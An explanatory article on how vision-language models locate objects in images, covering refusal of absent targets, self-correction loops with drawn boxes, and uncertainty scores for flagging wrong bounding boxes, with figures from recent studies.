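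An image generator that edits a picture can redraw any part of it, so it may have drawn what appears inside the circle to match the request. The overlay therefore has to come from ordinary drawing code, which changes only the pixels under the line. You can check this by subtracting the original from the marked copy. With the 2-pixel outline around the man, 448 of the 8.3 million pixels should differ if the copy is saved in a lossless format. A user in the Hacker News thread compared two copies of another picture this way, ignoring small differences to exclude the effects of compression.

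Letting a model write the drawing code is less risky than letting it redraw the picture. Meta suggests asking Muse Spark for a web page that shows the original image with boxes placed over it by percentage. The man's box would start 15.6% from the left and 69.4% from the top. The picture stays unchanged if the page loads the original file, but the model could still miscopy a number. A fixed program that reads the raw coordinates avoids that error too.

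Newer image generators don't remove the problem. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* describes one version of the successor, Sunburst, as suited to work that needs tighter control across edits. Willison gave it a line chart and asked it to add a raccoon scientist studying the chart, and it did. Better control should reduce accidental changes elsewhere in the picture, but it would also make an invented object harder to notice.

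### When the target isn't there

In the raccoon case, the model wrongly assumed the target was present, and the request presupposed it too. Context makes the model's error worse. *From Routing Signals to Selective Review* (2026) points out that asking about an object deleted from a picture is a harder test than asking about an unrelated object, because the surroundings still suggest that the deleted object is there. The instruction card had the same effect. GPT-4o made false finds in the telescope test without any such hint.

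*GroundingME* tests whether models can refuse a description that fits nothing in the picture. Of its 1,005 descriptions, 201 contain a deliberate mistake, such as the wrong colour or the wrong printed number, and the prompt allows an empty answer. Without a reasoning step, 16 of the 25 models never refused, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, refused 7.0% of the false descriptions. Seven models that could reason first refused between 1.5% and 9.5%. Human judges did far better on a sample of 100 descriptions, 51 of them false. They sorted 91 correctly, and the paper's figures imply that they caught 45 of the false ones.

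Other tests give much higher refusal rates for some of the same models. The table combines the *GroundingME* results with those from *Teaching MLLMs to Say No* (Yang, Ling and colleagues, 2026). Yang, Ling and colleagues used gRefCOCO, an extension of RefCOCO that includes descriptions with no target, and FineCops-Ref, which includes false descriptions made by changing words or editing the picture.

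| Model, without reasoning | *GroundingME* | FineCops-Ref | gRefCOCO, three test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.5% | 5.3% | 3–6% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0% | 58.3% | 70–77% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0% | 51.6% | 57–66% |

The newer models have evidently learned to refuse sometimes. Yang and colleagues observe that stronger models notice gross mismatches but still struggle with a wrong attribute or relation. That would explain the zeros, since a false description in *GroundingME* is often dozens of words long and differs from a real object in one small detail. The prompts also differ, which may account for part of the gap. The *GroundingME* figures are more relevant to crowded images, where a false description usually has a near match.

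Models tend to answer with a box because, in ordinary training for this task, every description has a target. Even a random box might occasionally overlap the target, while the answer "none" is always wrong. Adding false descriptions to the training data teaches models to refuse, but they can learn to refuse too often, because saying "none" is easier than drawing a good box. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on equal numbers of true and false descriptions, its refusals of false ones rose from 5.3% to 95.4%, but its accuracy on objects that were present fell from 73.6% to 30.1%.

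To fix this, they used reinforcement learning with uneven rewards. When the object is present, a good box gets 1, a bad box 0 and a refusal −1, so the model does better by trying than by refusing. They also halved the weight of false descriptions in training. The resulting model refused 61.1% of false descriptions and gave boxes for the rest, while keeping 69.6% accuracy on objects that were present.

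Asking whether the object is present before asking where it is improves results and takes less compute. Ma and colleagues included descriptions taken from other pictures in their test. When asked for a box, Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 17% of these descriptions and Qwen3-VL-8B refused 66%. Both models did better with a yes-or-no question. Counting good boxes and correct refusals together, Qwen2.5-VL scored 84% with the question and 66% without it.

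Asking whether the described object is there also helps when the description is slightly wrong. Li and colleagues released a set of RefCOCOg descriptions with altered details, and Qwen3-VL-8B refused only 30.5% of them when asked for a box. When Ma and colleagues asked whether the described object was there, the two Qwen models rejected 87% to 91%. These are ordinary photographs, though, and in Willison's picture Claude answered yes about a raccoon it couldn't find.

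When the model's answer is a refusal, there is no box to draw, so confirming the refusal means searching the whole image. For the invented scene, a program could cut the image into 640×360-pixel windows that overlap by at least 60 pixels, so that at least one window contains each 40×60 target whole. That takes 49 windows, in seven columns and seven rows. Checking them all is tedious but feasible for one image, but few people would do it for a thousand.

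## Whether a model can correct itself from its own drawn box

A person who sees a misplaced box on an overlay can ask the model for another one. It would be cheaper to give the marked picture back to the model and let it make the correction itself. This plan rests on four premises:

1. The model uses what the drawn box shows.
2. It can tell whether the box is right.
3. If the box is wrong, it can propose a better one.
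4. It stops once it has the right box.

If the model has wrongly boxed the man with the white umbrella, it has to notice the umbrella, find the flag elsewhere in the crowd, and keep the new box in the next round. Unlike zooming, drawing a box adds no detail, because only the line is new.

### A loop that seemed to work

Tripathy and Krishnan (2026) built this loop around Qwen3-VL-4B in *Iterative Visual Thinking and the Self-Correction Mirage in VLM Grounding*. The model reads a referring expression, writes brief reasoning and gives a box. A program draws the box on the image in semi-transparent red and returns the image with an instruction to find and correct the errors. This correction step happens twice, so each question produces three boxes. The 505 test questions came in equal parts from RefCOCOg, Ref-Adv and Ref-L4.

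The untrained model reached an IoU of 0.5 on 79.6% of the questions when it answered once in the ordinary way. In the loop, its last box reached that threshold on only 17.0%.

About 31 points of that drop came before the program had drawn anything, probably because the loop uses a different prompt. The first box can't have passed more often than the best of the three, which passed on only 48.7% of the questions. The last readable box also scored 48.7%, so the further fall to 17.0% comes entirely from final answers with no readable box.

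Tripathy and Krishnan then trained the model to use the loop. They collected its first boxes on training questions, kept those with an IoU of at most 0.85, and built a series of boxes leading from each one to the true box. A larger model wrote reasoning for every step, and the small model learned from these examples. In an earlier attempt, the examples started from randomly shifted true boxes, and the model learned to begin with a poor box. A second stage used reinforcement learning, with a reward based mainly on the IoU of the last box.

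After training, the best of the three boxes passed on 82.0% of the questions, 2.4 points more than the untrained model's single answer. The evaluation picked the best box for each question by comparing all three with the true box, which a user doesn't have, but the first version of the paper reported the result as an improvement. Tripathy and Krishnan rescored the same boxes with rules that a user could apply.

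| How the final box is chosen | After learning from examples | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| First answer, no loop | 79.6% | 79.4% |
| Last box | 64.0% | 73.9% |
| Stop when two successive boxes nearly coincide | 64.4% | 75.6% |
| Stop when the box barely moves | 68.5% | 75.6% |
| Stop at the first box the model is at least 50% sure of | 69.3% | 75.6% |
| Take the box the model is surest of | 72.3% | 76.2% |
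| Take the best box, using the true box | 82.0% | 82.0% |

Every usable rule does worse than keeping the model's first answer. Reinforcement learning made revision less harmful, mostly by teaching the model to change its box less.

### Counting only the gain a user would get

A score that keeps the best of several tries can never be lower than the score of the first try, so it will make almost any loop look useful. Tripathy and Krishnan propose two measures to report with it:

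honest gain = best score of any usable rule that runs the loop − score of the first answer

oracle gap = score when the true box picks the step − best score of any usable rule, including stopping at the first answer

Here is an invented example with five requests. The numbers are IoUs, and a box passes at 0.5.

| Request | First box | Second box | Third box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man with the flag | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
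| Fountain | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Clock | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Bicycle | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Red kite | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Three of the five first boxes pass, which is 60%. If we use the true box to pick the step for each object, the man with the flag passes too, and the score rises to 80%, an apparent gain of 20 points. A user who always takes the last box gets only the bicycle, or 20%. A user who stops when the box stops moving gets the fountain and the bicycle, or 40%. The honest gain is therefore 40 − 60 = −20 points, and the oracle gap is 80 − 60 = 20 points, which is all of the apparent gain.

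For the real system, Tripathy and Krishnan report honest gains of −11.1 points after learning from examples and −3.8 after reinforcement learning. These figures exclude the rules based on the model's own confidence, but including them still gives losses, at −7.3 and −3.2. The oracle gaps are 2.4 and 2.6 points.

### Does the model use the drawn box?

To test this, Tripathy and Krishnan kept the model's first answer as text and changed only the box drawn on the image. The program drew the model's own box, the true box, or the true box mirrored through the centre of the image. The table gives the mean IoU of the next answer with the true box. The first answers had mean IoUs of 0.72 and 0.71.

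| Box drawn on the picture | After learning from examples | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| The true box | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| The mirrored box | 0.55 | 0.61 |

Drawing the correct box helped by only 0.01, and the new answer was still worse than the first. With the correct box drawn, the model corrected 14–18% of the first answers that had missed, compared with 11–13% when it saw its own box. It didn't follow the mirrored box either, although that box made its answers worse. Tripathy and Krishnan conclude that the loop reacts to whether a box is drawn and hardly at all to where it is.

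That is a fair description of this loop, but it doesn't show that the model can't see the box. The instruction was to correct the errors in the red box, and the training examples left out nearly perfect first boxes, so the model had little practice in accepting one. The true box also conflicted with the coordinates the model had just written. Under those conditions, a model could see the drawn box well and still move away from it.

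A simpler test suggests that reading the overlay is itself difficult. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning GUI Grounding with Spatial Reasoning from Visual Feedback*, showed Qwen2.5-VL-7B a white image with a red box and a black cursor and asked whether the cursor was inside the box. There was no object to identify and no crowd. The model did well when the box was near the centre of the image but failed towards the edges. The same model did better after it was trained to move a cursor on screenshots, although it had not been trained on this test.

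### Can it tell a right box from a wrong one?

Tripathy and Krishnan drew each box, asked the trained model whether it was correct, and used the probability of "yes" as the model's confidence. This confidence correlated with IoU at only about 0.22, so it accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in IoU. The average confidence was about 0.40 even though most of the boxes were right.

The model could also give wrong boxes with high confidence. When asked for a motorcycle parked in front of a truck, it boxed a more prominent motorcycle in the foreground at every step, with about 95% confidence. In another case, it boxed the right sports player with an IoU of 0.96, then moved to a different player while its confidence stayed at about 90%.

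After reinforcement learning, the box with the highest confidence was the best of the three in 84.6% of cases, while the first box was the best in 90%. Choosing by confidence was therefore worse than always keeping the first box.

Liao, Mahmood and colleagues (2025) found more encouraging results on an easier task in *Can Large Vision-Language Models Correct Semantic Grounding Errors By Themselves?* They gave models a marked region and asked them to name what was in it, so the models never had to place a box. Repeated self-correction improved accuracy by up to 8.4 points. The table gives figures from the 2024 version, *Can Feedback Enhance Semantic Grounding in Large Vision-Language Models?*, for 100 crowded photographs from the ADE20k collection.

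| Source of the feedback | LLaVA-1.5 | ViP-LLaVA | CogVLM | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, first answer | 35.9% | 35.9% | 16.0% | 40.4% |
| The model, told to review its answer | 28.5% | 25.7% | 9.1% | 23.0% |
| The same model, answering yes or no in a separate query | 40.3% | 36.5% | 18.6% | 42.4% |
| The true label, answering yes or no | 53.2% | 53.1% | 22.1% | 53.3% |

All four models scored worse when told to review their own answers. A separate yes-or-no question raised all four scores by 0.6 to 4.4 points without using the true label. The method in the last row does use the true label, so its scores are an upper bound, like the 82.0% in the drawn-box study.

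A judge can help on this task without being very accurate. Liao and colleagues report that LLaVA's yes-or-no answers about a crop were right 64.1% of the time. Always answering "no" would have scored about the same, because about 64% of the names LLaVA first gave were wrong. They also found that models sometimes kept a name after the judge had rejected it.

The trained cursor model was poor at a related judgement. When Zhao and colleagues asked it whether a crop of a screenshot contained the target, it flagged 31% of the crops that had missed the target, but also 20% of the good crops. About one crop in ten had missed, so in 1,000 crops the model would flag about 32 bad crops and 179 good ones.

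### Can it propose a better box?

In the drawn-box study, about a fifth of the first boxes had an IoU below 0.5. Choosing the best step for these cases raised their mean IoU only from 0.10 to 0.20, so most were still failures. The apparent gain of 2.4 points is 12 questions out of 505.

Tripathy and Krishnan argue that verification is the limiting factor and that better refinement steps won't help without a trustworthy judge. The lack of a judge explains why the loop does harm, but their figures also suggest that the refinement steps are weak. Even a perfect judge would have gained only those 12 questions, because the model seldom produced a right box after a wrong one.

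The best evidence that a model can improve a box comes from *CoEvolve* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which splits the work between two trained versions of Qwen3.5-9B. The first writes three to five reasoning steps, each with a box, and then an answer. The second, the editor, receives the whole response but no drawn box, and rewrites all the coordinate digits at once while keeping the reasoning text fixed.

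The editor was also trained to leave good boxes alone. If the starting box already had an IoU of at least 0.9, the training target was usually that same box. If the editor had produced a clearly better box with an IoU above 0.9, that box became the target. Otherwise the target was the true box. Tripathy and Krishnan's examples included none that taught the model to keep its starting box.

The table shows results on 30,969 test expressions from the RefCOCO family. The system always edits twice and never uses the true box at this stage, so these are the scores a user would get.

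| System | Mean IoU | Boxes with IoU ≥ 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, one ordinary answer | 0.822 | 60.6% |
| *CoEvolve* before editing | 0.807 | 59.8% |
| Editor trained without a starting box | 0.835 | 62.2% |
| *CoEvolve* after two edits | 0.857 | 68.6% |

The ordinary answer is the fair baseline, because *CoEvolve*'s own first answer is slightly worse. Over that baseline, the full system gains 8 points at an IoU of 0.9, and 2.9 points at 0.5 on the wider set of eight RefCOCO tests. It also beats the editor that had no starting box, by 2.2 points at 0.5 and 6.5 at 0.9, so a starting box mainly helps the editor fit the object more tightly.

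The paper's largest figure needs more caution. Sun and colleagues deliberately damaged true boxes until their mean IoU was 0.588, and one edit raised it to 0.862, a gain of 27 points. But plain Qwen3.5-9B averages 0.822 on the same expressions with no box, so a model that ignored the damaged box and answered the question from scratch would gain about 23 points. The damaged boxes also came from the right object, so the test gives little evidence about whether a model can correct a box around the wrong man. The edit made 15.5% of the boxes worse.

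An editor that keeps the reasoning text fixed is also limited by what that text describes. If the text describes the wrong person, such as the man with the umbrella, the editor will probably just draw a neater box around him. Sun and colleagues say that the editor's scope excludes errors of meaning that new coordinates can't resolve.

### Does it know when to stop?

The loop Tripathy and Krishnan tested always prompted the model for another correction, but Zhao and colleagues let their model end the loop. Their model locates buttons and menu items on screenshots by moving a cursor. At each step it receives the screenshot with the cursor drawn at its latest position, then either gives a new position or answers "STOP".

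Without training, a model can become less accurate when it tries to correct itself. On ScreenSpot-v2, Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 88.8% with one answer to 36.3% with up to four moves. GPT-4o did gain from visual feedback without training, though from a very low starting point. It improved from 17.5% to 21.7% with up to ten moves, and to 25.5% when it stated how far to move the cursor instead of where to put it.

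Training used reinforcement learning, with a reward for ending close to the target and penalties for four mistakes:

- stopping outside the target
- reaching the target and then leaving it
- ending further away than the first guess
- returning to the same position

The penalty for stopping too early mattered most. Without it, the model learned to accept whatever position the cursor was in, and the share of ScreenSpot-Pro questions on which it moved the cursor more than once after the crop fell from 9.4% to 0.1%.

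The trained model determines when to stop without access to the true box. Its score on ScreenSpot-Pro rose from 45.3% with one step to 56.5% with up to four. Nearly all of the gain came with the second step, which brought the score to 56.0%. For large screenshots, that step uses a higher-resolution crop around the first answer. The third and fourth steps together added half a point, or about eight of the 1,581 targets.

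The cursor may have helped more during training. GTA1, a model of the same size that learned to answer in one step, scored 54.0% with the same kind of crop. Zhao and colleagues' model scored 2.5 points higher after training on 8,000 examples, while GTA1 trained on 64,000.

Some of the model's corrections look like real self-correction. When asked for "Edit Class Settings", it detected that its cursor was on the "Class Defaults" button beside it and moved to the correct button. In other cases it lost track of the task. In one, it placed the cursor on a checkbox it was supposed to select, then wrote as if it had already clicked the checkbox and moved on to the OK button.

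A visible cursor may not be necessary. *Recurrent Latent Visual Search for GUI Grounding* (2026) trains a model to update its focus over the visual tokens internally, without redrawing the screen. The model used 3.5% more computation than a matched one-step model and scored 56.3% on ScreenSpot-Pro, compared with 53.2%. Here too, the answer doesn't depend on the true box.

### When a second attempt pays

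These mixed results make more sense once the first answers are taken into account. Suppose a judge accepts or rejects each first box, and the model replaces the rejected ones. Then

gain = w × c × r − (1 − w) × f × s

Here w is the share of first boxes that are wrong, c is the share of those wrong boxes that the judge catches, and r is the share of the caught boxes that the model replaces with a right one. Among the first boxes that are right, f is the share that the judge wrongly rejects, and s is the share of those rejected boxes that the model then replaces with a wrong one.

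In the drawn-box study, w was about 0.2 and r about 0.12, so even a perfect judge would gain only 0.2 × 0.12 = 0.024, or 2.4 points. If the judge also rejected 6% of the right boxes and the model spoiled half of those, the gain would disappear.

LLaVA had a similar r for naming errors. After a correct "no", it replaced about 15% of its wrong names with right ones in the first round. Because 64% of its first names were wrong, the gain was 9.6 points. Starting error rates probably also help explain why GPT-4o gained from moving a cursor while Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which was right 88.8% of the time at the start, lost so much.

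Tripathy and Krishnan studied one small model, with two refinement steps, on pictures with one target per request. Crowded pictures leave more room for improvement. Claude Opus 4.8 found the character in 37.7% of the WaldoBench scenes, so w is about 0.62. If r were still 0.12, a perfect judge would raise accuracy by about 7 points. Under the same assumption, a judge could reject well over a third of the right boxes before the loop lowered accuracy.

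But r may well be lower in a crowd. Sato and colleagues found that a model that has chosen a lookalike tends to choose it again, and drawing a box around the wrong man doesn't make the right one easier to see. Larger models might propose better replacements. None of these studies ran the drawn-box loop on a current frontier model, so their results don't rule out self-correction by GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

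### Why a separate judge may do better

A model asked to judge its own box will probably repeat its first mistake, because it receives nearly the same visual tokens the second time and its earlier reasoning is still in the conversation. Liao and colleagues removed both problems for the open models by starting a new conversation for the judge, giving it only a crop of the region, and asking it one yes-or-no question. This also turns a question about position into one about recognition, which models are usually better at.

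The same model acted as the judge in their experiments, so changing the input can help without changing the model. LLaVA judged better from a crop than from the full picture with a red mark, while ViP-LLaVA, which was trained on marked images, did better with the mark. Tripathy and Krishnan gave their judge the full picture with a box drawn on it, the kind of input LLaVA did worse with.

A different model, or one trained only to check boxes, might do even better because it would be less likely to make the same mistakes as the model that drew the box. Tripathy and Krishnan suggest training such a checker as the next experiment.

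For a crowd, the judge needs a much more specific question than the one Liao and colleagues used, which asked whether a crop contained something like a "wall". "Does this crop contain a man?" would get a yes for nearly every wrong box in the street. If the model is usually right, the judge also has to accept almost all the right boxes, and no judge in these studies came close to that.

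## Finding doubtful boxes without drawing them

Inspecting every overlay is impractical when a model runs on a thousand pictures. A user can instead compute a doubt score for each answer, which should be higher when the box is wrong, and look only at the boxes with the highest scores.

The usual measure of such a score is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen wrong box has a higher doubt score than a randomly chosen right one. Suppose two wrong boxes score 0.9 and 0.3, and three right ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a wrong box with a right one, and the wrong box scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A useless score has an AUROC of about 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a user can't infer from a high AUROC how likely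 any one box is to be wrong.

### How sure the model was of each digit

The score that takes the least computation averages the log-probabilities the model has already computed for the coordinate tokens and treats a low average as doubt. In their study of wrong-object errors, Cui and colleagues measured an AUROC of only 0.612 to 0.665 for this score, depending on which of the six models produced the boxes.

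Averaging is part of the problem, because a model can hesitate over the last digit of a perfectly good box. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *How Many Pixels Is a Digit Worth?*, measured each digit's uncertainty by its entropy:

H = −Σ p × ln p

The sum runs over the possible tokens. H is 0 when the model is certain and 2.30 when all ten digits are equally likely. For models that click on computer screens, the entropy of the hundreds digit alone had an average AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.77 for the tens and 0.65 for the units.

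Their score therefore weights the entropies of the hundreds, tens and units digits by 100, 10 and 1. In one pair of examples, a correct click had an entropy of 0.19 at the hundreds digit and 2.29 at the units digit, while a wrong click had 2.06 and 0.27. A plain average made the correct click look more doubtful. The weighted average ranked them correctly, giving 0.35 for the correct click and 1.90 for the wrong one. On ScreenSpot-Pro, the weighted score reached 0.79 to 0.90 for the three main models, compared with 0.76 to 0.88 for an unweighted average.

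The weights work less well in a crowd. On the 0–1000 grid, the left edge of the man with the flag is at 156 and his neighbour's is at 171. A model unsure which man to box is therefore uncertain at the tens digit, which counts a tenth as much as the hundreds. Li and colleagues saw a similar effect when the click and the target's centre had the same hundreds digits. For one model, the tens digit then had an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.75 for the hundreds digit. No weighting helps when the model writes the wrong man's coordinates with near certainty.

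### Asking the same question again

A model that is guessing may give a different answer when run again. In *SafeGround*, Wang, Fan and Wang (2026) sampled ten clicks for each question, grouped them into regions of the screen, and scored how widely they were spread. The score's AUROC ranged from 0.63 to 0.82 across six screen-clicking models. The score beat the average token probability on all four models where they could compute both. The method needs ten extra runs per question, and when Li and colleagues tested it on their own three models, it did worse than the weighted digits from a single run.

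The second question can also use a slightly altered picture. Cui and colleagues added a plain strip to the left side of each photograph, asked the model again, moved the new box back by the width of the strip, and took 1 − IoU between the two boxes as the doubt score. A stronger version averages the score over seven variations, including sampled answers, image compression and added noise.

IoU makes this check too strict for tiny targets. Two boxes that both mark the man with the flag, but are offset by 10 pixels horizontally and vertically, get a doubt score of 0.55. In a crowd, it would probably work better to test whether the centres of the two boxes are closer together than neighbouring people are.

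### Errors that come back every time

Asking the model again can't expose a mistake that it repeats. For the four Qwen models that Cui and colleagues tested, between 21% and 48% of the wrong boxes stayed in nearly the same place (an IoU of at least 0.5) under all seven variations. If a white umbrella and a white flag in the crowded street look alike at the model's resolution, they still look alike after the picture moves a few pixels.

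The best study of such errors is about text. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked language models factual questions and called an error self-consistent if the main answer and fifteen sampled answers were all the same wrong answer. Larger models made far fewer errors of other kinds than smaller models did, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

A score based on agreement had an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on the rest. This drop follows almost directly from the definition of a self-consistent error. The drops in other scores are more worrying. The AUROC of token probability fell to between 0.46 and 0.63, and that of classifiers Tan and colleagues trained on the models' internal states, using labelled answers from the same dataset, fell from 0.86–0.96 to 0.75–0.86.

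Confident errors also restrict what a threshold can do. Wang and colleagues used labelled examples to set a threshold that would, with 95% confidence, keep the share of wrong clicks among the accepted ones under a chosen limit. For one model, GTA1-7B, no threshold met any of the limits they tried below 46%, because some wrong clicks had doubt scores as low as those of correct clicks.

### A second model, or a record of past mistakes

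Different models often make different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. The comparison below, from Cui and colleagues, covers about 1,150 expressions for COCO photographs. It gives AUROCs for detecting all wrong boxes, with Qwen3-VL-8B as the second model.

| Source of the doubt score | Runs per question | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-4B |
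|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate token probability | 1 | 0.720 | 0.714 | 0.676 |
| Same model, shifted picture | 2 | 0.765 | 0.787 | 0.690 |
| Same model, seven variations | 8 | 0.837 | 0.834 | 0.780 |
| Box from a second model | 2 | 0.861 | 0.835 | 0.800 |

For finding doubtful boxes, one answer from another model was at least as useful as seven more from the same one. But the second model has to be able to follow the description of the object. When Cui and colleagues used a small general-purpose object detector as the second model, it did not measurably improve a score they already had. Two vision-language models can also pick the same lookalike, and then their agreement is misleading.

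Disagreement can also be used to choose which questions to pass to another model. Wang and colleagues passed Holo1.5-7B's doubtful clicks to Gemini 3 Pro. On ScreenSpot-Pro, Holo1.5-7B scored 52.4% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 53.3% on their own, and the combination scored 58.7%.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding*, argue that any score taken from the model inherits the model's biases. They use a set of labelled examples instead. For each new answer, their program finds examples with similar wording and pictures, and estimates how likely the new box is to be right from how well the model did on them. This needs only one run of the model per question. A question unlike any of the examples counts as uncertain.

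The record did not beat asking the model again, however. On one RefCOCO test set with Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the record's AUPRC (another measure of ranking, out of 100) was 86.0, compared with 89.9 for agreement over five altered copies and 92.3 for the two combined. The gain also disappeared when the labelled examples came from a different kind of picture, so using the record on crowded streets would require labelled examples of crowded streets.

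### Reading the model's internal state

A probe is a small classifier, often just a weighted sum, that predicts something from the vectors inside a model. After training on boxes that people have marked as right or wrong, it gives a doubt score from the same run that writes the answer. *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 scores on four open models and four sets of screenshots. The most reliable group was probes and related scores that measure how unusual the internal state is. The best of them reached an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.89 in each of the sixteen combinations of model and screenshot set.

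Labelling boxes is expensive, and a probe may not recognise a kind of error missing from its training examples. Cui and colleagues avoid most of the labelling with a score they call the self-prediction residual:

1. **Collect answers.** Run the model on about 2,000 referring expressions. Save each box it writes and its internal vector h at the last token of the prompt, just before it writes the first coordinate.
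2. **Fit a linear map.** Find the matrix W and vector c for which W × h + c comes closest to the model's own boxes. Nobody has to mark the true ones.
3. **Read a rough box.** For a new question, apply the map to h. The result is a guess at the box the model is about to write.
4. **Compare.** The residual is 1 − IoU between the rough box and the written one.

The method puts the residual and a probe's score on the same scale, then adds half the residual to the score. Like the residual, the probe needs no labels. It learns to predict how far the model's box would move if the model were asked again with a shifted image or a sampled answer, so the extra runs happen only during training. The researchers used labelled data only to choose the weight of one half. At test time, the whole calculation added at most 13% to the model's answering time.

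On the questions in the table above, this combined score reached 0.829, 0.848 and 0.858 from a single run, which is clearly better than seven variations for Qwen3-VL-4B and about equal for the other two models. Cui and colleagues had looked at these questions for two of the three models while designing the method, so these figures may be slightly too high. On 1,200 new questions, the combined score reached 0.781 to 0.812 across the six models.

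### Why a poor locator can catch a good one

The rough boxes are much less accurate than the written ones. On the three models for which Cui and colleagues compare the two, 39% to 47% of the rough boxes reached an IoU of 0.5, against 85% to 88% of the written boxes. But the rough box only has to be close enough to tell one object from another.

Suppose a 640×480 photograph shows two people, with the correct person at (50, 100, 250, 400) and the other at (380, 100, 580, 400). The rough box is 60 pixels too far right and 40 too low, at (110, 140, 310, 440). If the model writes the correct box, its IoU with the rough box is 0.44, so the residual is 0.56. If it boxes the other person, the boxes don't overlap and the residual is 1. The rough box is too inaccurate to use as the answer, but the residual is still lower for the right person than for the wrong one.

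This works only if the rough box differs from the written one when the written one is on the wrong object. In the experiments, the rough box in such cases tended to lie about a quarter of the way back towards the right object. The residual was much weaker at detecting boxes of the wrong size around the right object. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, its AUROC on these boxes was 0.604, compared with 0.786 for the probe.

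Much of the residual's signal reflects how confusing the question is, so it isn't necessarily evidence that the model has better information than its answer shows. When Cui and colleagues replaced a model's residual with the average residual of the other five models on the same question, the detection of wrong-object errors improved about as much. Some of the signal is specific to the model. When one model was right and another had boxed the wrong object, the residual correctly identified which had erred in 61% of cases, against 50% for guessing.

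### Reviewing 200 boxes out of 1,000

Suppose a model has written 1,000 boxes, of which 150 are wrong, and 60 of those are on the wrong object. A person has time to check 200. Averaged over the six models, the fifth of answers with the highest probe scores contained 51.8% of all errors and 50.5% of the wrong-object errors. Adding the residual changed these shares to 52.4% and 60.7%. Applied to the example, they give:

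| How the 200 boxes are chosen | Wrong boxes found | On the wrong object | Other errors | Wrong boxes left unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 30 | 12 | 18 | 120 |
| Probe alone | 78 | 30 | 48 | 72 |
| Probe with residual | 79 | 36 | 43 | 71 |

Using the residual mostly changes which kind of error the reviewer finds, with six more boxes on the wrong person and about five fewer loose ones. This is better for a robot that has to pick up the right object, but worse for a program that needs exact edges. Ranking by coordinate probability would have found only 30.9% of the wrong-object errors, or about 19 of the 60.

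These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every wrong box, which is optimistic when the box fits neatly around a lookalike. More than 70 wrong boxes remain among the 800 that nobody checked. On another set of COCO questions, catching 95% of the errors also meant flagging 49% to 59% of the correct boxes. At those rates, the reviewer in the example would have to check roughly 560 to 645 boxes to find nearly all the wrong ones.

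### Tiny targets and closed models

The residual's gains come from tests on COCO photographs, where the questions nearly always ask for a fairly large object. The rough box is typically off by 7% to 8% of the side of the image. In the invented picture, the horizontal error would be nearly 300 pixels, about seven times the width of the man with the flag. The rough box would almost never overlap him, so the residual would almost always be 1, whether the model had boxed him or somebody else.

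Cui and colleagues found evidence of this on another photo collection, Objects365, and on aerial and satellite images. Adding the residual lowered the AUROC by 0.032 for targets narrower than about twice the rough box's typical error. They suggest not relying on the residual if more than half of a model's boxes are that narrow. Cropping to a 400×225 window might make the residual useful for the man, who would then be just wide enough by their rule. But nobody has tested this on a crowded scene, and the score would compare him only with the people inside the window.

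Probes and residuals also need access to the model's internal vectors, which the large vendors don't provide. Kumar and colleagues could run only 8 of their 27 scores on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The ranking of those eight on an open model barely predicted their ranking on the closed ones, with an average correlation of 0.08. Asking the model for a confidence rating had an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.97 for Gemini and 0.48 to 0.70 for Claude, depending on the screenshots. Kumar and colleagues advise choosing a score only after testing it on labelled examples from the intended model and kind of picture.
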